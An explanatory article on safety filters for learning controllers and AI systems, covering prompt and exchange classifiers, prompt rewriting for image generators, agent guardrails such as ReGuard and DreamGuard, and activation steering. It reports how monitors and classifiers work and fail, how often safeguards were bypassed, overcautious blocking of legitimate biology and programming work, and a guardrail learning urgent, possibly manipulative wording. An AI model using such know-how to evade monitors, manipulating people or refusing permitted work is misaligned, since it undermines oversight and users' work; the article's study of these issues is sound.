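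The comparison overstates the filter's benefits because both learners started with a controller that aimed for a headway of 2.5 seconds. Many of the early violations therefore probably came from following too far behind, which is not dangerous. At 5 m/s or more, the reward at each step was minus the squared difference between the headway and 1.5 seconds, or −1 at a headway of 2.5. At those speeds, a filter that keeps the headway between 1 and 2 seconds guarantees a reward of at least −0.25 before the learner has learned anything, so some of the apparent gain in learning speed came from the filter's corrections rather than from learning.

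The filter took about 30 milliseconds to check each action, which is fast enough for a car that updates every half second. But it slowed training, and an average episode took about 130 seconds of computing. The safe set excluded states from which a violation might become unavoidable within ten steps, or five seconds. The proof requires continuing the calculation until the set stops shrinking, so the filter used an approximation of the set the proof covers.

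Li, Li and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison in *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints*, for a tray that carries tools between work stations. They modelled the tray as a mass on a spring with a damper, which a magnet could pull but not push. The tray had to touch the station at no more than 0.5 m/s, and its speed limit tightened over the last 1.7 metres. Its mass could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 kilograms, and an unknown force of up to 1 newton could push it in either direction.

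The filter kept the tray within its limits even when that force always pushed in the direction of travel, and in 500 further runs with random disturbances. If those runs were independent, the violation rate in similar conditions is below about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. In theory the rate is zero, so the runs are more useful as a check that the software matches the theory.

The researchers then gave an already trained learner a tray of 1.3 kilograms and moved the station from 5 to 5.5 metres away, so that it had to adapt. Over 20 repetitions, the learner without a filter broke the limits less and less often but never stopped. The learner with the filter never broke them, and both moved the tray to its target satisfactorily. The reward included a penalty for violations, which was always zero with the filter, so comparing rewards again favours the filtered learner. The new mass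 was within the range that the filter allowed for. The guarantee would not have applied to a tray of 2 kilograms, which is outside that range.

In both simulations the filter reduced performance little or not at all, but Li and colleagues note in the cruise-control paper that the best policy a learner can find depends heavily on the size of the safe set, the region the filter allows. If the best way to do a task lies outside that region, the learner won't find it with more training.

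### Dependence on the filter

A learner that trains behind a filter may never learn to behave safely by itself. In both of these comparisons, the researchers tested the filtered learner only with its filter in place. There is reason to expect unsafe behavior without the filter, because during training they credited each action the learner requested with the reward that the filter's corrected action earned.

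Suppose the learner requests full acceleration when the car ahead is already close, and the filter brakes instead. The headway stays near its target, so the reward is good, and the learner learns that requesting acceleration works well in this situation. If it requests braking on another occasion, the filter passes the request, and the car's behavior and the reward are the same. The rewards give the learner no basis for preferring braking, even though requesting acceleration would cause a crash with the filter switched off.

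Li and colleagues chose this method because it lets the learner explore every action as though the filter didn't exist, which they suggest may help it find the best policy. The choice is reasonable if the filter will always be in place.

One remedy is to penalize corrections. Fang and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning in which the learner receives

$$\tilde r = r(x,u) - M\,\|u_{\rm req} - u\|,$$

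where $u_{\rm req}$ is the requested action, *u* is the action that the filter applied, and *M* is a large constant. A request that passes unchanged earns its full reward. In the example, a request to accelerate at 3 m/s² that the filter changes to braking at 3 m/s² costs the learner 6*M*, so it soon learns to request braking. The learner finds out which actions are dangerous without having to carry them out.

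The penalty can make a learner slightly too cautious if it chooses from a fixed list of actions. Suppose the filter allows acceleration of up to 0.7 m/s² and the list contains only 0.5 and 1. Requesting 1 would give the car 0.7 but incur a penalty, so the learner will probably choose 0.5. Fang and colleagues tested their filter with a different learning method, so their paper doesn't show how much the penalty reduces dependence on the filter in practice.

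Another remedy is to record the corrected action as the one the learner chose. The learner then credits the reward to the action that produced it, so its estimates for safe actions become accurate. But the learner never receives any information about the actions that the filter rejected. A neural network will still estimate their value, and if an estimate happens to be high, the learner will keep requesting that action. Combining the two remedies avoids this by giving the corrected action its true reward and the rejected request a penalty.

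Li and colleagues used corrected actions more directly in the tool-tray simulation. After training, they recorded the learner's actions, as corrected by the filter, in many states and trained a second network to imitate them. This network ran without a filter and needed over 95 percent less computing time on average. It still brought the tray to a soft landing in the simulation they report. However, it isn't guaranteed to stay within the limits, because a small imitation error near a limit can carry the tray past it. They recommend it only where slight violations are tolerable.

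## Is the text of a command enough to tell whether it is safe?

Most of the commands in the earlier sections were numbers, such as a speed or a steering angle, but people give commands to language models and image generators in words. Engineers have begun connecting language models to factory machines so that operators can command the machines in words too. A filter on such commands may block a prompt that looks dangerous, rewrite a prompt so that the output stays acceptable, or check a command before a machine carries it out. Many of these filters receive only the text, whereas a governor tests each command together with the system's state, because its admissible set consists of command-state pairs.

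### One command, two correct answers

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, studied this question in chat interfaces for industrial controllers, the computers that run factory machines. In their main example, an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" for a machine with a light curtain, a safety sensor that detects when something interrupts its beam. If the beam is clear and the other safety conditions hold, the machine may run. If something blocks the beam, the speed has to be zero, so the correct answer to the same command is to deny it.

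Let σ(*c*, *s*) be the correct answer for command *c* in state *s*. A filter that receives only the text is a function *f*(*c*). If the correct answer is "allow" in state $s_1$ and "deny" in state $s_2$, the filter still gives the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. A filter that allows the command with probability *q* is right with probability *q* in the first state and 1 − *q* in the second, so its expected number of correct answers out of two is

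$$q + (1-q) = 1.$$

The proof holds no matter how capable the filter is. The filter can do better only if it receives the state or passes the decision to a component that has it. The slider's governor needed the state for the same reason.

### Testing four language models

Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of cases. In each pair, the same command is safe in one case and unsafe in the other because the machine is in a different state. In 12 of the pairs, the states differ in only one variable. For example, "Switch the heater on" is safe when a mixing tank is at 40 degrees and unsafe when it is at 92. The pairs cover a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. The filling station's rules came from a real controller's program, and the researchers wrote the rest.

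The researchers tested four models with publicly available weights, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. Each model received the command alone, then with the safety rules, then with both the rules and the machine's state. They asked each question five times, used the most common answer, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both cases right.

| | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
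|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The three successes without the state were luck, because the two prompts in each pair were identical and the models' answers varied from one repetition to the next.

Mistral Small 24B and Mistral 7B could not tell safe cases from unsafe ones when given only the commands, but accuracy alone would have hidden this. The full test had 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe, so Mistral Small 24B scored 66 percent by denying everything, while Mistral 7B scored 34 percent by allowing everything. A test with more safe cases than unsafe ones would have reversed their ranking.

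The researchers also swapped the two states in each pair, which should reverse both answers. The answers reversed correctly in 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs, in the order of the table. The better models were therefore responding to the values and not just to a longer prompt. Llama 3.1 8B still denied 94 percent of the cases when it was given the state, so providing the information does not ensure that a model uses it.

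An ordinary program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. This was almost guaranteed, because the same rules defined the correct answers. The score confirms that the rules and the state were enough to decide every case, but it does not show that the rules would keep a real machine safe. Engineers who have already written the rules as formulas have little reason to use a language model to apply them.

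The test is small, and its designers wrote most of it. The models tested are far weaker than the best ones of 2026, which would probably do better when given the state. Nobody carried out the commands on a real or simulated machine, and the state information was always complete, current and clearly labelled. These limitations affect the models' scores but not the proof.

### What the text can settle

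Some commands are unsafe in every state, and the text and the rules can be enough to identify them. Of 35 commands that asked for a value outside the permitted range, Mistral 7B denied 8 without the rules and 32 with them. Mistral Small 24B denied all 35 with or without the rules, but without them it also denied all 49 commands labelled harmless. With the rules, it denied 18 of those 49.

The text of a command is often enough to recognize a request to bypass a protection. But if the command claims that a supervisor has approved the bypass, the text can't show whether that claim is true.

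Taukoor and colleagues also tried two ready-made guardrails, which are models trained to detect harmful text. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of the 49 harmless commands. An instruction to set a motor's speed contains no harmful language for such a model to detect.

The researchers recommend translating the command into a specific change, reading the machine's state from a trusted source, and checking every applicable rule before allowing or denying the change. Like a governor, the filter then uses feedback about the machine's state, but it still doesn't look for the nearest safe command. It also checks the rules at one moment, without predicting what happens next. If someone reaches through the light curtain a second after the check, the machine needs time to stop. A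 governor with a model of the machine could limit its speed beforehand so that the machine stops soon enough. Taukoor and colleagues therefore advise keeping the controller's own safety interlocks.

### Prompt classifiers

AI companies mostly filter prompts with classifiers, smaller models trained to recognize dangerous requests. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced "constitutional classifiers", trained on examples generated from a written set of rules. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86 percent to under 5 percent. They also required 23 percent more computing and refused 0.38 percent of real queries.

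That system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that a harmful reply could look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. As in the light-curtain problem, the check lacked information it needed. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the prompt while the model is still generating the reply.

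Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the new one. The rate halved, but with so few weaknesses, this is only limited evidence that the new design is stronger. If the designs were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about one time in four.

The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a much cheaper test in front of it. As a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to give a score for harmfulness. The probe covers all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a full classifier. For that traffic, the final score is

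$$z = 0.55\,z_{\rm probe} + 0.45\,z_{\rm classifier}.$$

| | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

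A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is one query in 2,000. It includes justified refusals, so it is not a false-alarm rate. These classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower range of subjects than the classifiers on newer models cover.

The probe is the part most like a governor's state measurement, because it reads the activations, which are part of the model's state while it writes. But its score describes the text so far and doesn't predict what the rest of the reply will say. When the score is too high, the system blocks the rest of the reply and doesn't look for a similar one that would be acceptable.

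### Margins and missing context

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity and for most of biology and chemistry. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. An outside tester found that the model complied with none of the tester's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks. When a classifier intervenes, a weaker model answers instead. This resembles a governor's fallback more than a refusal does, but it leaves the request unchanged and relies on the weaker model being less able to do harm.

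The classifiers also have a margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are designed to block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. A governor's margin comes from a bound on errors, but no such bound exists for a prompt classifier, so its designers have to choose the margin by testing and judgement.

A wide margin can block much legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and that an August update cut the number of biology queries passed to the weaker model by about 85 percent. After researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, a new classifier blocked that method in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming work.

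Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per programming session, partly because the company had decided to permit searches for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more skilled at cyberattacks.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made a similar trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the cybersecurity safeguards on its top model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. It acknowledges the inconvenience to legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. These comparisons with earlier safeguards don't show what share of harmless requests the classifiers block.

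Some outside evidence on the share of dangerous requests stopped comes from biology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models it tested refuse over 90 percent of high-risk prompts, through a combination of training and separate safeguards.

Better classifiers cannot remove all of these errors, because the text of a request often does not show whether it is legitimate. A request to break into a company's network may come from a criminal or from a consultant the company has hired to test its defences. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorization, and it blocks such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. Its access programmes vet people in advance. Vetted users get Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, so the same request can correctly receive different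 answers depending on who sends it. OpenAI has been extending its safeguards to take account of context from other conversations.

OpenAI has also tried to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. It trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as its safety policy allows, for example by explaining a subject in general terms without the details that would make the answer dangerous. Like a governor, this approach aims for the most useful response within a limit. But the model learns this behaviour in training, and nothing in the method checks that a particular reply stays within the limit.

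### Rewriting prompts for image generators

Systems that rewrite prompts are closer to a governor, because they change the command and still produce an output. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes two that work without altering the image generator. One changes only the words a classifier identifies as the problem, and the other adds a suffix to the unchanged prompt.

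A prompt that looks safe can still produce an unsafe image. The system in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the image as well as the prompt. After it generates an image, a second model examines the image alongside the user's prompt and either keeps the image or rewrites the prompt. This cycle runs for up to three rounds.

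They tested it with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, on 300 prompts about subjects such as violence and self-harm. Automatic detectors classified each image as safe or unsafe, and another program scored how well it matched the original prompt.

| | Share of images unsafe | Match with original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.49 | not given |
| Rewriting from the text alone | 0.24 | 0.230 |
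| Image feedback, small model, 1 round | 0.18 | 0.233 |
| Image feedback, small model, 3 rounds | 0.13 | 0.212 |
| Image feedback, larger model, 1 round | 0.19 | 0.245 |
| Image feedback, larger model, 3 rounds | 0.16 | 0.239 |

One round of image feedback produced fewer unsafe images than text-only rewriting, with no loss of fidelity. Further rounds made the images safer but less like what the user had asked for. One of the detectors had also supplied the reward during training, so the comparison favours the new method.

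The system often changed more than it needed to. About half of the original prompts produced acceptable images, yet the small model kept only 8 percent of the images in the first round, and the larger one kept 37 percent. A governor with an accurate model would have passed all the acceptable requests unchanged.

This difference comes partly from how Jeon and colleagues trained the rewriting model. The reward for an image *i* made in response to an original prompt $p_0$ was

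$$R(p_0,i) = S_{\rm safe}(i) + \beta\,S_{\rm match}(p_0,i),$$

with a bonus for keeping the current image. Because the two scores add up, a good match can compensate for a lower safety score. A governor doesn't allow that trade. The rewriting system also has no safe fallback. If the model hasn't approved an image after three rounds, the user gets the last one anyway. With the small model, this happened in about 85 percent of cases.

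Other papers report lower rates of unsafe images. *SafeGuider* (2025) steers unsafe prompts towards safe images that keep the harmless parts of the request, and reports removing about 93 to 96 percent of non-sexual harmful content. *PromptSafe* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and adds a learned set of numbers to the model's representation of it. In that paper's own comparison, 2.36 percent of *PromptSafe*'s images were unsafe, against 8.33 percent for *SafeGuider*. The papers use different prompts and detectors, so their percentages can't be combined into a single ranking.

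### No model of the response

A governor can find the nearest safe command because it has a model of how the outputs respond and a bound on the model's error. Nobody has anything comparable for prompts. The learning governor for fuel trucks relied on a cap on how much the outcome could differ between two similar situations. Text has no useful cap like this, since adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the wording but can reverse the meaning. A dangerous prompt and a safe one also have no reliable halfway point, so a filter can't search along a line between them as the basic governor does.

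OpenAI can predict how often a new model will break OpenAI's rules. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations, had the new model write the final reply in each, and used automatic labels to count the replies that broke the rules. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its policy on harassment. When OpenAI checked the method on an earlier model, the forecast rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but they don't predict its reply to a particular prompt.

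Exchange classifiers and image feedback make up for the missing prediction by inspecting the output before the user receives all of it. A machine's movement can't be inspected this way. Refusal is also a less dependable fallback for machines. A chatbot that refuses every request is useless but mostly harmless, whereas a filter that denied every command to a mixing tank would stop an operator from switching off an overheating heater.

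## Can a governor correct an AI agent instead of stopping it?

An AI agent takes actions as well as writing text, so stopping it partway through a task can be unsafe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and a guardrail blocks its next steering command, the car hits the obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) conclude from cases like this that a guardrail has to recover from danger as well as detect it. They trained a guardrail, ReGuard, to do both.

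Their argument builds on *Human-AI Safety*, which holds that nobody can judge an AI's output in isolation, because the harm depends on what people do next. That paper separates what people value, which an AI should try to increase, from what they need, such as not being injured or financially ruined, which it must always protect. Protecting those needs means allowing for how people might respond over many steps. An AI that prepared for every possible response would be far too cautious, so its designer sets a range of responses to allow for, much as a governor's designer sets a bound on disturbances. The range might exclude responses in which people knowingly do something harmful.

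The paper proves that a filter can then keep the interaction safe whatever the AI tries to do, provided that the interaction starts in a state where the fallback works, people stay within the assumed range, and the filter correctly predicts whether the fallback would still work after each proposed action. The theorem defines failure by the AI's own assessment, so it doesn't cover harms the AI fails to notice, such as the effect of an insult on the user. *Human-AI Safety* predicts that learned filters will offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare catastrophes would remain possible.

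### A score based on outcomes

ReGuard starts with a failure margin, ℓ(*s*), which measures how far the world is from failure, regardless of how the agent's output is worded. For a shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart, and for a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.

The agent learns about the world only through text, such as the contents of a web page. ReGuard therefore works with *z*, an encoding of the recent text and actions. Its value function, *V*(*z*), comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with *z* in place of the physical state. *V*(*z*) is the smallest margin that would occur under the safest policy, or rule for choosing actions. ReGuard learns a related function, *Q*(*z*, *a*), which gives the value if the agent takes action *a* now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The monitor passes an action if its *Q* is positive.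 Otherwise, the recovery policy replaces it with the action that has the highest *Q*.

Suppose a $50 budget applies only at checkout. The cart holds two $30 items and three $15 items, and the agent can remove only two more items. Removing both $30 items leaves $45, so removing one of them now scores 5. If the agent removes a $15 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is $60, so that action scores −10. The monitor rejects removing the $15 item, even though it makes the cart cheaper, and the recovery policy removes a $30 item instead.

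ReGuard learns *Q* by reinforcement learning in a simulator, from the equation

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Bigl\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Bigr\},$$

where *s′* and *z′* are the next state and text history, and γ is a discount factor, set to 0.99. If γ were 1, wrong answers would satisfy the equation too. For example, a function that gave every situation the same very low score would pass. With γ below 1 there is only one solution, and each full update brings the estimate closer to it.

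The discount makes the monitor give less weight to distant failures. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure and is −1 from then on. With γ at 0.99, the score is negative only if the failure is fewer than 70 steps away.

Training a language model this way can make it produce gibberish. Developers usually prevent that with a penalty for differing from the original model, but the penalty would shift the scores, and the monitor depends on whether a score is above or below zero. ReGuard instead chooses only among the original model's most likely tokens (words or parts of words). When it writes whole sentences, it also adds a multiple of *Q* to the original model's score for each token.

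### Driving from a text description

In the driving simulation, a car moved at constant speed past two round obstacles, and at each step the driver chose left, right or straight ahead from a written description. Pandya and colleagues call this a standard toy problem in control. They chose it because they could calculate nearly ideal behaviour for comparison, and they don't propose that language models should drive cars. ReGuard was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model. Training it took 66 hours on one graphics card, while training a filter that received the car's exact position instead of text took one hour.

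The table shows how each system did when it drove the car by itself.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The third driver learned from a language model that judged whether each action would keep the car safe. Success rose to 81.9 percent when the judgements came from the exact-position filter instead, so the language model's judgements had been limiting the driver's performance.

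GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025. Neither was trained on the task, and GPT-5 had almost no time to reason. The results are good evidence that a small model can learn a recovery policy from text, but little evidence of how well a current model would drive with more time to reason.

ReGuard's monitor wrongly blocked only about 1 percent of the actions from which the best policy could have recovered, but it detected only 56 percent of the actions from which ReGuard's own recovery policy would fail. Overestimating the recovery policy's ability in this way is more dangerous than blocking an action unnecessarily. Intervening at a score somewhat above zero should catch more of the actions the monitor missed, but also cause more unnecessary corrections.

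### Why one step ahead is too late

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter on other language models driving simulated cars, without retraining it for each one. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard they had trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. When that guardrail predicted a crash, it stopped the simulation. This gave it the lowest failure rate, but no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail, and a real car can't avoid a collision this way.

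They also gave this one-step monitor a recovery policy, which had reached the goal 81.9 percent of the time on its own. The success rate still hardly improved, because the monitor switched to it too late.

The robot with weak brakes from the earlier examples has the same problem. At 3 m/s it needs 4.5 metres to stop. If it updates once a second, a monitor that checks only the next step won't detect a problem until the robot is less than 3 metres from its limit, and by then no policy can stop it in time. ReGuard's monitor and recovery policy come from the same function, so the monitor is meant to intervene while recovery is still possible. More cars reached the goal with ReGuard than with any other guardrail that worked from text.

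### A shopping cart and a backseat driver

The shopping test used a simulated online shop, a budget of $50 and only eight starting carts, from each of which the agent could remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each got seven carts under budget (87.5 percent), while the small model ReGuard was built from got five (62.5 percent) without the extra training. GPT-4o needed no special training, and Pandya and colleagues suggest that models may already have good recovery behaviour for tasks that are common on the web.

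In another driving test, ReGuard could only give advice. A second language model played a human driver and chose the steering after reading ReGuard's one-sentence advice. The success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, and the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. With a simulated driver who heeded only urgent-sounding advice, the success rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. For this driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capitals.

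The exact-position filter gave ReGuard the correct steering direction, so the test measured whether ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out the right advice. In a version where the adviser spoke at every step, the untrained model with the same help reached 82.4 percent with the ordinary driver, compared with ReGuard's 84.9 percent, so most of the benefit in that version came from being given the correct direction.

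ReGuard also intervened in 62 percent of time steps with the ordinary driver and 72 percent with the other, which a real person might find unbearable. A system that learns which wording changes people's behaviour could learn to manipulate them. *Human-AI Safety* acknowledges that others could use such methods to exploit people.

### The simulator and the definition of failure

ReGuard learns from outcomes, so it needs a simulator that reports them reliably. Such a simulator is easy to build for a car on a flat plane but hard to build for a negotiation or a company's email. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge this as an open problem. *Human-AI Safety* proposes using language models to simulate people, but a guardrail would then learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated drivers always took good advice, the guardrail would wait too long before warning a real driver who was stubborn.

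Each ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of failure, and a new definition may require another long training run, which took 150 hours for the shopping version. Pandya and colleagues leave this to future work and list possible sources for a definition, such as written rules, models that judge outcomes, or formal logic. Some needs differ from person to person. *Human-AI Safety* gives the example of a severe allergy, which an AI can learn about only from its user, possibly long after training ends.

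ReGuard has no formal guarantee of safety, but Pandya and colleagues reply that existing guardrails have none either. They add that the method approximates the safest possible policy, and that engineers could test a trained guardrail to put a statistical bound on its failures. This is a fair defence of ReGuard in comparison with guardrails that only block, but it doesn't make a failure rate of 18.8 percent acceptable in a real car.

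### Newer predictive guardrails

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, trained a guardrail on recorded agent sessions. It has a world model, a learned model of how a situation changes after each action. Before every action, it estimates the risk of immediate harm and the risk that the session is heading towards harm. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and then create a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file. If the harmful action comes at step *T*, the training label for an earlier step *t* within a fixed window is

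$$e^{-(T-t-1)/\rho},$$

which is 1 for the step just before the harm and smaller for earlier ones. The constant ρ sets how quickly the label falls.

DreamGuard can pass, hold or block an action, but it has no recovery policy. It intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3 percent of unsafe long sessions. When it guarded agents as they worked, it reached a safety rate of 72.9 percent and preserved 90.4 percent of task utility. Each check took 25 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues set its thresholds using safe sessions, which limits false alarms in similar sessions but does not limit missed harms.

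*SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate computers, in which a language model predicts the consequences of each action. An analysis of its failures found that such a guardrail is limited by the quality of its reasoning and its written safety policy.

The most critical test so far is by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They tested four recent models on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. In one condition, a world model checked each proposed action, and the agent had to revise any action it blocked. The table compares this condition with one that used no prediction.

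| Agent | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Household tasks confirmed as done safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four agents safer on the digital tasks, though two of them completed noticeably less work. On the household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. The check also multiplied the number of tokens processed by about 6.3 on the digital tasks and 3.2 on the household tasks. When the agents received the predictions only as advice, two of the four became less safe on the digital tasks.

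Zhao and colleagues found that the predictions were less reliable further into the future, where a recovery policy depends on them most. Safety gains sometimes persisted after the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider. Even when the researchers verified the predictions for individual actions, violations occurred later in the task.

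These results are a reason to doubt that ReGuard's success with a toy car will carry over to open-ended work. They don't refute its approach, because the agent in these tests had to find its own alternative to a blocked action, whereas ReGuard supplies one that it has learned from outcomes.

### Steering the model's internal state

A filter can also act inside a language model, before the harmful words appear. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat the activations in one layer of the model as its state, *z*. Their failure margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text is offensive, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A small neural network learns *V*(*z*), the lowest margin that the text would reach if the model continued unaided. The filter then adds a change *u* to the activations:

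$$u = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(z) > \alpha,\\ \arg\max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le R} V(z+\varepsilon) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here α is the threshold for intervening and *R* is the largest permitted change. In practice, the filter tries random changes of that size or smaller and applies the best one.

Like a governor, the filter looks for an adjustment that would keep the system safe without further intervention. But it can't fall back on repeating the last command, as a governor can. If every change it tries leads to offensive text, it can only apply the least bad one or stop the model.

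Karnik and Bansal tested the filter on five open models, using prompts that normally led to offensive text. The better of their two versions made 54 to 85 percent of the replies inoffensive, depending on the model. On average, it predicted offensive text 7 to 10 tokens ahead. With Llama 2 7B, it recognised 98 percent of offensive replies but also flagged 25 percent of inoffensive ones.

Steering can also damage the meaning of a reply. One steered reply contained a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Steered replies generally scored lower than those from rival methods on the usual measure of coherence, which compares the reply with the prompt. Some of that gap may be desirable, since a good reply to an offensive prompt often changes the subject.

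If *V* were exact and the model always chose the most likely next token, a negative value would mean that offensive text was certain to follow without intervention. But the network only approximates *V*, and chatbots commonly choose tokens partly at random, so the measured success rates do not guarantee safe output. They also come from the same classifier that defined failure, so any offensive text it misses counts as a success.

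### Choosing among proposed outputs

Another way to avoid refusing is to have the model generate several outputs and release one that is probably safe. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with a chance constraint, like the probabilistic limits that some governors use. In the paper's language test, OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, generated 16 candidate answers to each prompt. A classifier labelled each harmful or harmless, and the system chose among those whose estimated risk was below a set threshold. If none qualified, it returned an apology and a refusal.

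The classifier makes mistakes, so the system estimates its reliability from a set of labelled examples. Suppose a fraction *q* of candidates are harmful. The chance that a candidate is harmful although the classifier passed it is at most

$$\frac{q\,a^{+}}{q\,a^{-} + (1-q)\,b^{-}},$$

where $a^{+}$ and $a^{-}$ are upper and lower bounds on the share of harmful candidates that the classifier passes, and $b^{-}$ is a lower bound on the share of harmless ones. If 10 percent of candidates are harmful and the classifier passes 2 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest, the actual risk is about 0.25 percent. With bounds of 4, 1 and 85 percent, the formula gives 0.52 percent. The system could then release answers under a 1 percent limit but not under a 0.5 percent limit.

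The bounds are needed because the system also trains on the labelled examples, which makes the classifier look better on them than it is. To compensate, Kim and colleagues count a harmful example as passed if any classifier output within a distance ξ of the actual one would have passed it.

The bounds provably hold if ξ is large enough, the examples are similar enough to the inputs the system will receive, and some mild mathematical conditions are met. The user also has to supply *q*. In the language test, the share of harmful answers stayed below every threshold tried. But another model supplied the labels, so this result covers only what that model labels as harmful.

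The limit also applies on average, and some prompts can be much riskier than others. If all 16 candidates are harmful and the classifier has an independent 2 percent chance of passing each one, at least one will get through 28 percent of the time. The estimate therefore has to be for the answers the system releases, which can be much riskier than a typical candidate.

Kim and colleagues show that more labelled examples allow a better trade-off between safety and performance. But their upper bound on the number of examples needed grows as $\alpha^{-n}$, where α is now the permitted error rate and *n* is the number of dimensions of the input. With ten dimensions, halving the error could take about a thousand times as many examples, and text inputs have far more than ten dimensions.

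All of these methods assume that somebody has already defined harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes rejecting any action that is too likely to violate a safety constraint, even when the constraint is uncertain. The system would keep several interpretations of a written rule and give each a probability based on the evidence, to avoid committing to a wrong one. The paper leaves open how to turn this theory into a practical guardrail.

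## How is a governor verified?

Most guardrails for AI agents come with test results but no proof. A governor for a machine can have both, because engineers can describe the machine with equations. The designer has to establish five things, shown here for the slider from the earlier examples:

1. **The safe set contains no state that breaks a limit.** If the command is within one unit of the slider's position, the push is never more than 1.
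2. **Some allowed command always keeps the system inside the set.** For the slider, repeating the last command does.
3. **The model's error bound covers the real machine.** If the governor assumes that its sensor is accurate to within 0.1, the sensor really is.
4. **The software computes what the mathematics specifies.**
5. **Each update finishes before the next one is due.**

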